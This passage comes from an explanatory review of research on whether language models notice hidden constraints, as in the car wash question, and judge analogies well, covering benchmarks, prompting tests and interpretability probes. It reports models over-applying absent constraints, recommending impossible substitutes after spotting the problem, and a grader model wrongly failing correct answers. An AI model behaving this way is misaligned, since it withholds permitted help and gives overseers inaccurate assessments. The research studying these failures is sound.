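s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and a score of 2.2 means that the model gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive". For comparison, they asked about walking or driving to a coffee shop, where no car needs to be present. These are some of the results:

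| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance where it drives for coffee | First distance where it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

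The constraint lowered the score in every model, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. But the score still fell with distance in much the same way as it did for coffee (the correlations between the two curves were 0.80 to 0.97). In six of the seven models, the preference for walking at short distances was too strong for the constraint to reverse. Qwen3-32B still recommended walking when the car wash was a kilometre away.

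GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little bias toward walking, so its correct answer is fragile. In Opper's February test, where models also had to give a written reason, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it. If it controlled the decision, they argue, the car-wash curve would be a flat line below zero. That standard may be too strict, because a long distance is another reason to drive. Even a model that fully took the constraint into account could become surer of "drive" as the distance grew. In similar tests with a price, or with a heavy purchase to carry home, most models also had sloping curves but chose correctly at every value. Better evidence of a problem is that six models changed their answer to the car-wash question somewhere between 200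 metres and 3 kilometres, although the right answer is to drive at any distance.

The method also measured only the models' immediate answers. It recorded the probabilities of the two words before the model wrote anything, although several of these models normally reason before answering.

### Five kinds of hidden constraint

The second study, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), tested how widespread the failure is. It has 500 everyday questions in which something obvious, such as a short distance or a low price, points towards an action that a hidden constraint may rule out. Li and colleagues gave them to 14 models, ten times each. On the 142 basic questions where the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but the type of constraint made a large difference:

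| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of them right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%.

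Capability and scope are closest to choosing a substitute, because the tempting option cannot do the job. The models did fairly well on both, which fits the object-replacement experiments, where stronger models usually rejected tools that plainly would not work. It also suggests that the car wash question, which made language models look very bad at practical reasoning, tested one of their weakest points.

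Accuracy also varied with the strength of the misleading detail. Li and colleagues wrote 19 of the scenarios in three versions. In one scenario, for example, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the most misleading version of the detail, 76.1% with the intermediate version and 84.3% with the least misleading.

HOB also contains versions without the constraint, on which 11 of the 14 models did worse. This hints at excessive caution but doesn't establish it, because the two versions often differed in other ways and a language model graded the answers. Li and colleagues found that such graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade. In a separate check on the third study's answers, they removed the constraint from the questions but told the grader, GPT-5.4, about it. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made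 no mistakes when its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### CORE-100

The third study, CORE-100, fixes these problems with 100 closely matched pairs. The two versions of a question differ by a few words at most. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version and two auditors confirmed that nothing else relevant had changed. Ten models then chose between two labelled options, seven times per question:

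| Solver | Constrained action when the constraint applies | Constrained action when it does not | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 86% |
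| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | 93% |

All ten models applied absent constraints (in 12% to 39% of trials) more often than they missed real ones. An ordinary test, which includes only questions where the constraint applies, therefore overstates every model's accuracy. It also ranks the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on those questions but fourth on balanced accuracy. It usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 of the 100 scenarios, but there was no scenario in which it usually missed a real constraint. Llama 4 Scout usually chose the constrained action in both versions of 39 scenarios and usually missed the real constraint in another 19.

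The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios, which removed ambiguous questions on which people disagreed.

Presence was again the hardest type. Across the models, 73% of answers to presence questions respected the constraint, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types. When the user wanted new tyres from a shop across the street, the models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on all of the presence questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on 96%, and GPT-5.4 on 47%. Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is therefore too sweeping.

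Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 87% to 98%, while an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric cover made almost no difference. So the weaker models could usually use the constraint when it was stated, but had mostly failed to identify it without being told. Similarly, people often fail to think of an analogy but can use it after a hint.

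These are the July 2026 versions of the models, and newer ones may do better. There seems to be no published paired test of models released since then. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a recent test of a related weakness, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, which is consistent with occasional failures like the car wash, but the score doesn't separate missed constraints from invented ones.

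### What a cautious answer shows

Missing a constraint can do more harm than inventing one. Someone who walks to a car wash has to go back for the car, while someone who needlessly drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card. Selectivity counts the two errors equally, so it measures whether the answer depends on the constraint, not how much harm the advice would do. A developer who cares mainly about safety could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint in the forced-choice test, to DeepSeek R1, which had higher selectivity but missed 4%.

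The invented constraints affect what we can conclude from a correct answer. Suppose a user asks whether fresh lemon juice can replace bottled juice in canned tomatoes, and a model correctly advises against it. The model may have considered that the acidity of fresh juice varies, or it may advise against most changes to a canning recipe. Asking the same question about lemonade, where fresh juice is excellent, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model objects to fresh juice there too, its first answer is poor evidence that it considered the acid's purpose.

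General caution is also unreliable, because it only works if the model can identify the cautious option. Fresh lemon juice is a familiar food and citric acid is a white powder with a chemical name, so a model that picks whatever sounds safer could easily recommend the lemon juice. An adviser that rejects too many replacements can also fail people, such as someone with a sulfite allergy who needs an alternative to bottled juice.

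### Salience bias

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *salience bias* for a model's tendency to focus on details that stand out, such as numbers, and overlook a basic requirement of the task. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as described. Some involve a substitute that looks right but cannot do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water or a photograph of banknotes for paying. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation, and a good answer points out the problem instead of supplying a plan. Medical exam questions with a misleading familiar pattern exploit a similar weakness.

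Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, the best result of the 12 models. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. On average, the models did worst when a tool lacked a necessary property, as the slotted spoon does. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided only 30.3% of these traps, but GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8%, its best result on any kind of trap. The models also avoided fewer traps as requests contained more distracting figures.

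These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tested candidate requests on a strong model during construction, rewrote those it handled too easily, and kept ones it failed. Every request in the set is also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Like an ordinary test of hidden constraints, SaliTrap therefore can't show whether a model objects when it shouldn't.

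Its most useful result concerns models that identified the problem but complied with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases and avoided the trap in 27.1%, so it complied about six times out of ten when it had identified the problem. Wu and colleagues put the rate at 86.2%, but they exclude cases where a model identified the trap at once and refused. A model that does this may explain how to use a replacement even after identifying that it cannot work.

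Wu and colleagues then retested four models on such cases, asking about the underlying fact without the original task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. That is convincing for the cases they retested, but by definition the model had already shown some awareness of the problem in those cases. The experiment provides little evidence about the responses in which a model carried out the whole task without objecting, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 60.0% of Doubao-Seed-2.0's. Some of those failures may come from missing knowledge.

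### Prompts that make a model state the goal first

If models have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, a better prompt might be enough. Jo tested this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method called STAR that job candidates learn for interviews. The model has to describe the situation, state the task, choose an action and give the expected result, in that order. Each version of the prompt got 20 trials, with the car wash 100 metres away:

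| Instructions given to the model | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, with STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, with STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with notes on the circumstances | 100% |

The model had the facts it needed, including that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but it still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. STAR added no information, and Jo attributes its success to the step where the model states the task. In all 17 correct answers, the stated task was mainly about moving the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about moving the person.

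When Jo challenged the wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model nearly always corrected itself if it had answered without STAR, but it corrected two of its three wrong answers when STAR was the only addition. The numbers are tiny, but a model may plausibly be less likely to abandon a conclusion after writing out a structured argument for it.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt alone, the model correctly chose driving in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of a working interview coach product, which had more than 60 lines of instructions. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

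Jo's explanation is that other instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one response from a manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, worked out that the car had to be there and finally recommended driving.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also told the model to act as a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and either instruction could have lowered its score. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt that left out STAR, so it isn't clear how much of the perfect score was due to the method. Both studies also asked a single question whose answer was always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored 100%.

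Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 questions. The prompts asked four models to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be reached, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Of the 12 comparisons, all specified in advance, only one showed a reliable improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple comparisons. Breaking down the goal raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already one of the best models, by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

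Another prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, and to check whether the answer would still reach the goal. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the constrained action 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint, and the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the drop in selectivity. Wu and colleagues report large gains from prompts that tell a model to check whether a task is feasible, but they tested these prompts only on impossible tasks, where objecting more often always raises the score.

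The CORE-100 results may understate how much prompts help, however. The models had to put their choice on the first line, so any reasoning in the visible answer came after the conclusion. Jo blames this order for the failure of STAR. On HOB, where models answered freely, listing the necessary conditions helped GPT-5.4. The share of questions it got right ten times out of ten rose from 71.8% to 82.4% with the constraint and from 58.9% to 70.9% without it. For Llama 4 Scout, the same prompt raised the score without the constraint from 28.4% to 58.2% but lowered the score with the constraint from 66.9% to 57.0%.

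Li and colleagues say that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways for them to explain why the results disagree. The position of the answer may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. GPT-OSS-120B can reason before it produces a visible answer, yet breaking down the goal still lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.06. As with the reasoning prompts in the object-replacement experiments, the effect depends on the model and the exact instructions. A fairer test of STAR would use matched pairs and let the model finish reasoning before choosing.

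## Evidence from inside the models

A model's answer about canning may not show whether the model reasoned about acidity or repeated a memorised rule, but researchers can sometimes tell from the numbers it computes while producing the answer. A language model passes text through layers, often several dozen of them. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called its *activations*, which depend on the token and the text before it. Anyone can read and change the activations of an open model, but outsiders can't do this with closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so most of the evidence comes from smaller and older models.

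### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes questions where acidity is critical, such as those about canning, from questions where it isn't, such as those about lemonade. She runs many questions of both kinds through the model, saves the activations *h* at one layer and token, and fits the weights *w* and *b* in

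p(acidity is critical) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

If the probe is accurate on new questions, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. This may not be the information she was looking for, since a probe could do well here by detecting the word "jar". The model may also never use the information, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions.

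A probe can also learn the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. (They call the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity", which is unrelated to selectivity in the car wash tests.) Random labels don't solve the problem with the word "jar". That requires either comparing the probe with a classifier that is given only the words, or using questions that mention jars when acidity doesn't matter.

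### Patching

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give an example with opposites:

- Clean prompt: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?
- Corrupted prompt: house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?

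The corrupted examples no longer show opposites, so the model has less reason to answer "dirty". The effect of copying one component's activations from clean runs is

effect = P(dirty | corrupted prompt with patch) − P(dirty | corrupted prompt)

A large positive effect means that the component helps produce the opposite. It can still be unclear what the patch carried, because activations from a late layer may contain the finished answer instead of the relation behind it.

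### Encoding a relation and applying it

A model may fail to *encode* a relation, meaning its activations never represent it, or it may encode the relation but fail to *apply* it. In the canning example, a model with the first problem doesn't represent that the juice supplies a known dose of acid, while a model with the second represents this but still recommends fresh lemons.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tried to separate these failures in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. A typical problem is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept an analogy only if the model gave the underlying facts correctly when asked directly and could not complete the analogy without the first pair. For each model, they then sampled 500 analogies that it got right and 500 that it got wrong.

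To locate the relation, they first blocked the final token from drawing on earlier words at several neighbouring layers. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. When the model was wrong, the word "as" also had a strong influence.

They then copied activations into a second prompt, which contained completed examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with an unfinished one. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as encoded. They could recover facts about the individual names whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but recovered the relation much less often when it had failed. One weakness is that the second prompt named the other half of the pair, so the model might have worked out the relation there instead of finding it in the copied activations.

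Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the wrong answers in two steps. They first edited the text, replacing the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had solved, such as another book and its author. If this failed, they patched the activations of the pair's second item, the author's name in this example, into the word "as":

| Wrong answers | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
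| Fixed by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Fixed by patching, out of those still wrong | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Fixed in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

When a new pair was enough, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. When patching helped, the relation was probably present at the author's name but had not reached the words where it was needed. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

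The patching figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best. The repairs also covered only three relations (authors, composers and official languages), and between 38% and 50% of the failures remained after both steps.

### Stories that share words

For stories, Lee and colleagues used 360 questions with two options, one analogous to the original story and the other with similar nouns. Chat versions of the models answered each question twice, with the options in both orders, and had to be right both times. Qwen was right both times on 197 of the 360 questions.

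A probe then had to tell from the activations whether the original was paired with the analogous story or the distractor. It was barely better than guessing in the early layers, but averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. The model may recognise structure, but the probe could also have done well by treating high word overlap as a sign of the wrong story, because the distractors were chosen for the nouns they shared with the original. Lee and colleagues report no control for this.

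Their second measure is harder to explain by shared words. For each token in the original story, they found the token with the most similar activations in the other story, and counted the pair if each was the other's best match:

alignment = mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When Qwen answered correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, even though the distractor shared more words with the original. When Qwen was wrong, the distractor aligned better in most layers. The alignment resembles the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, and the errors look like surface matches. The evidence is only a correlation, since nobody changed the alignment to see whether the answer changed.

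### Latin sermons and a gap that may be an artefact

If a probe finds the right analogy in a model's activations but the model gives the wrong answer, the activations may contain information that the answer doesn't show. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in analogies between stories from the ARN benchmark that illustrate the same proverb. They also looked for it in analogies between phrases with parallel structure in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, such as "health might be wounded, life might die".

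The task was to rank candidates by how well they matched an original. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every true match ranks above every wrong one:

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The gap appears only for the sermons. For the stories, which are much closer to advice, the probe did no better than the prompted model. Llama 1B chose the true match over a wrong one 49% of the time, so there is little sign of hidden knowledge there.

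Even the gap for the sermons is doubtful. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a ranking based only on the distance between phrases scored 0.98. Adding the activations improved this by 0.0002. The probe's activations came from whole sermons, so they could contain information about position, while the prompted models saw shuffled candidates with only a short context. A model with a billion parameters may also do poorly when prompted to score 20 candidates in a fixed format.

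McGovern and colleagues kept their probes small to limit how much the probes could learn on their own, but they report no test with random labels. Plain cosine similarity between activations is a better safeguard because it involves no training, and it already scored 0.89 on the sermons. The probe's own learning therefore can't explain most of its score, although position might still explain it.

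### Relations that survive a change of format

If a model represents a relation such as "opposite" abstractly, the representation should be similar in English, in French and in a multiple-choice question. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) looked for such representations in the attention heads of two Llama 3.1 models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. A few heads produced similar outputs for opposites in all three formats, and different outputs for categories such as apple → fruit. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a *concept vector*. This vector sometimes matched the correct relation even when the model's answer was wrong, which is another sign that a model can encode a relation without applying it.

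They found no such heads for "previous" and "next". The larger model named the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98% accuracy. But it solved only 35% of letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, and none when ten or more letters were out of place. The search could detect only linear patterns. Several newer models solve most puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, so these results may not apply to them.

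Opiełka and colleagues (2026) added two Qwen models and more relations, including cause and effect (rain → wet). They ranked the heads by how consistently each encoded a relation across formats, and separately by how much patching each one changed the answer. The two top-20 lists shared zero to four heads, depending on the model, so the heads that represented the relation most abstractly were mostly not the ones that affected the answer most.

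A test with the word "salty" shows the difference. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with French translations, and Llama 3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added a vector from one set of heads to the model's activations. These are the largest increases in probability:

| Source of the vector | Heads that drive the answer | Heads that encode the relation |
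|---|---|---|
| Opposites in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Opposites in French | start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The attention heads that drove the answer encoded the relation together with the format of the questions it came from. The more abstract vectors worked across formats, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation.

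This is fairly strong evidence that surface form can affect how a model applies a relation it has encoded. But language and brackets are a different kind of surface feature from the resemblance between fresh and bottled lemon juice. Abstract structure also seems to contribute directly to some answers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads in Llama3-70B that convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other. Later heads predict the next variable in the pattern and retrieve the matching token.

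### Inside the car wash problem

The distance tests by Li and colleagues compared only questions and answers, and their paper named probing and patching as the next step. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, took that step with 100 everyday scenarios. They trained probes to tell whether the hidden constraint applied or had been removed, and tested them on scenarios that the probes had not seen. They then took the final token's activations from a version that stated the constraint and patched them into the version that left it unstated. The score is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one:

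| Model | Probe accuracy | Score before patching | Score after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | +1.40 | +7.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.0% | +0.49 | +0.42 |

In Qwen, patching multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 590, but it had little effect when the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS, patching had almost no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that information about the constraint is present in the models but does not reach the decision.

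The patching results don't establish this. The activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so the Qwen result shows that the model can use the constraint when told, but not that it had inferred it. The GPT-OSS result covers only one layer and one token. Stating the constraint in the text raised that model's accuracy from 77% to 94%, so the information must reach the answer by some other route. As in the distance tests, the score measures only the model's immediate preference. The paper mentions a control that shuffles the source of the patch, but reports no results for it.

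Better support comes from the finding that the strength of the probe's signal hardly predicted how much a model favoured the correct answer (the correlation was 0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS). The signal was present, but the models' decisions seem to have depended mostly on other things. It is less certain what the signal represents, because Li, Krishnan and Padman report no comparison with a classifier that sees only the words.

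### Object functions

No published study seems to have probed a language model's activations for an object's function while the model chose a substitute. Gjerde and colleagues analysed the models' choices and written reasons, but not their activations.

The most closely related work is on images. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, tested whether CLIP, a program that places pictures and text in a shared vector space, could be used to identify what a robot can do with an object. They drew a line between the vectors for an affordance, such as "movable", and its opposite, and checked which end the picture was closer to. CLIP was right 48% of the time, about as good as guessing. Further training on labelled pictures raised this to 94%, but only to about 60% for affordances missing from that training. The training changed the vectors, so the higher score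 doesn't show the original ones contained the information.

Extending the finding from relations like "author of" to causal roles like "keeps the jar acidic" is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, because Opiełka and colleagues also tested cause and effect. But their examples were fixed word pairs such as rain and wet, while the role of lemon juice changes with the goal. A direct test could ask a model about lemon juice in canning and in lemonade, and train a probe on other ingredients to detect whether a fixed dose of acid matters. Researchers could then patch that signal from a canning question into a lemonade question and see whether the model starts rejecting fresh lemons.

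## Experiments on analogies in business and clinical advice

An adviser who reasons from an earlier case has to decide whether it fits. Suppose a drone manufacturer wants to stop selling its drones and charge customers by the flight hour instead. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging for jet engines by the hour is a better guide than the razor-and-blades business, because there too the manufacturer owns the machine, earns more when customers use it more, and bears the risk if it breaks down. Razors and blades may come to mind first, because that business also combines a durable product with regular payments. But a razor company earns its profit on the blades, while maintenance and spare parts would be a cost to the drone company.

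The example comes from *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, in which Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) tested how well people and GPT-4 choose between earlier cases. The solver had a problem and could use either of two stories, both or neither to solve it, whereas in most story tests the solver only has to say which of two stories is the better match.

### Two stories and two problems

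The solvers were 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4, as it was in September 2024. They first read and summarised two stories:

- **Radiation:** This is the tumour puzzle from Gick and Holyoak's experiments, told with its solution of several weak beams from different angles.
- **Dolphins:** Shipwrecked sailors reported that dolphins had pushed them to safety. In fact, playful dolphins push swimmers in all directions, but only the sailors who went towards land survived to tell the story.

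Each solver then got one of two problems and had to suggest as many solutions as possible:

- **Factory:** A factory in a coastal city needs a new supply route. Neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything, and there is no room for an airport.
- **Training:** Employees volunteered for a pilot training programme and could quit at any time. Those who finished it reported a 23% rise in productivity. The company then made the training compulsory, and productivity fell by 8%.

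The radiation story fits the factory problem, since the factory can split its supplies between road and rail. The dolphin story fits the training problem, because employees who disliked the programme could drop out and go uncounted, like the drowned sailors. Puranam and colleagues diagrammed these causal structures in advance and counted a problem as solved if the answer used the right structure. They gave 92 of the students and 30 of the GPT-4 runs a hint that they could use one of the stories. Solvers also reported which story they had used.

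### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of reported stories that fitted the problem. *Recall* is the share of fitting stories that the solvers reported using:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A true positive (TP) is a fitting story that the solver used, and a false negative (FN) is one that the solver passed over. A false positive (FP) is an unsuitable story that the solver used, and a true negative (TN) is one that the solver left alone. With the hint, the counts were:

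| Solver and story | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, radiation | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| People, radiation | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| People, dolphins | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

GPT-4 never missed the right story but usually accepted the wrong one too, while people mostly failed to use the right story and seldom used the wrong one. Puranam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better at retrieving analogies and people are better at judging them.

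GPT-4's recall and precision are hardly evidence that it recognised the right story. It reported using both stories in 29 of 30 runs, although the hint mentioned only one, and a program that always answered "both" would get a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Selectivity, the measure from the car wash tests, is more direct. Here it is the share of solvers who used a story when it fitted minus the share who used it when it didn't. GPT-4's selectivity was 0.07 for the radiation story and 0 for the dolphins. People's was 0.13 and 0.26, which is better but still low.

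In all 30 runs without the hint, GPT-4 reported using neither story. The 107 students without a hint named the right story 16 times and the wrong one four times. GPT-4 seems to have treated the hint as an instruction to use whatever stories it had, which Puranam and colleagues call a demand effect. A user who asks a chatbot "What is my situation like?" gives it a similar instruction.

### Why GPT-4 solved more problems

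Despite its poor precision, GPT-4 solved the problems far more often than the students did:

| Problem | People, no hint | People, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6% | 9% | 7% | 100% |
| Training | 20% | 37% | 93% | 100% |

A problem counted as solved if the answer contained the right idea, wherever the idea came from. On the training problem, GPT-4 found the explanation in 14 of 15 runs without reporting that it had used the dolphin story. It had probably learned about biased samples from its training text. The task also asked for as many solutions as possible, so an answer that drew on both stories could get full credit even if it included a bad idea with the right one. Someone acting on the advice would have to work out which idea was right.

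Choosing the right story didn't guarantee a solution either. With the hint, 12 students reported using the radiation story for the factory problem, but only four of the 46 students given that problem solved it. So at least eight picked the right story and failed to draw the intended lesson from it. High precision in this experiment means choosing a suitable story, but the resulting advice may still be poor.

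### Surface and structural mistakes

Puranam and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in answers that used the wrong story. They called a mistake *surface* if it came from a shared feature, such as the sea in both the dolphin story and the factory problem, and *structural* if it carried over the wrong causal pattern. GPT-4's mistakes were overwhelmingly surface. In one answer, it drew on the dolphin story to suggest underwater drones for transporting goods. People's mistakes were more often structural. One student reasoned that the training had helped some employees and harmed others, like a strong beam that cures the tumour but damages the tissue around it.

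Some of these classifications are debatable. In an answer coded as a surface mistake, GPT-4 compared compulsory training to radiation that harms healthy tissue, and added that volunteers who expected no benefit could opt out of the pilot. The comparison is loose, but the remark about opting out is close to the intended explanation.

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026), the published version of the study, added seven models and ran each of the eight 64 times. Three of them, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reason before answering. With a hint, recall was again perfect or nearly perfect for every model except the small Mistral 7B. The reasoning models' precision rose to as much as 0.9, and Grok 3 mini's was higher than people's.

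The mistakes changed too. Between 50% and 100% of the reasoning models' misapplied analogies were structural, depending on the model and problem. A common structural mistake was to infer from the split beam that each department needs its own training. This is coherent and might be good advice, but it doesn't explain why the pilot's results were misleading. The earlier version had coded a similar answer from GPT-4 as a surface mistake, so the distinction between the two kinds is too loose to support much of a conclusion about how the models differ. There were also only 82 such answers across all eight models.

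No published study seems to have used this design to test models released in 2026. GPT-4's tendency to accept every analogy is best read as a historical result, since the tendency was already weaker in models from 2025.

### Screening by people

Both versions of the study propose that models suggest many analogies and people pick out the good ones, but neither tested this arrangement. Sen and colleagues list as open questions whether people would use a model's suggestions well and whether they would trust them too readily.

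The students' results give some idea of what to expect, because those with a hint had already received a short list of two stories. In total, they used the right story in 30 of 92 cases and the wrong one in 12 of 92. If people screened a model's suggestions at these rates, the share of good analogies would rise from 50% to 71% among those they kept, but they would discard two thirds of the good ones. A model would also explain how each story applies, which might help people recognise good analogies but might also make bad ones more convincing.

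The case for a human screener also depends on the model. It is reasonable for GPT-4, which barely discriminated between the stories, but weak for a model like Grok 3 mini, which did better than the students on this test at both finding and rejecting analogies. Such a model still makes mistakes, but the students were poorly suited to catch them.

Screening is even harder when the person doesn't know the field. The students were novices in strategy, but the two problems contained nearly everything they needed. The comparison with bottled juice fails because the acidity of fresh lemons varies, and a cook who asks about canned tomatoes may not know that. The same lack of knowledge that made her ask will make the comparison look sound to her.

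A more realistic task for a novice is to check one claim. If a model's advice is that fresh juice can replace bottled juice because both supply the same amount of acid, the cook can look this up in a canning guide. Sen and colleagues similarly suggest displaying the causal structure behind each analogy, for example as a diagram. This would help only if the model's output includes the property that matters, and nobody in these experiments tried it. Sen and colleagues also recommend weighing the harm from each of the two errors. A manager in a crisis may prefer many suggestions, some of them wrong, while an irreversible decision calls for stricter filtering. Advice on what is safe to eat needs the stricter filtering for the same reason.

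### Medical questions with a misleading pattern

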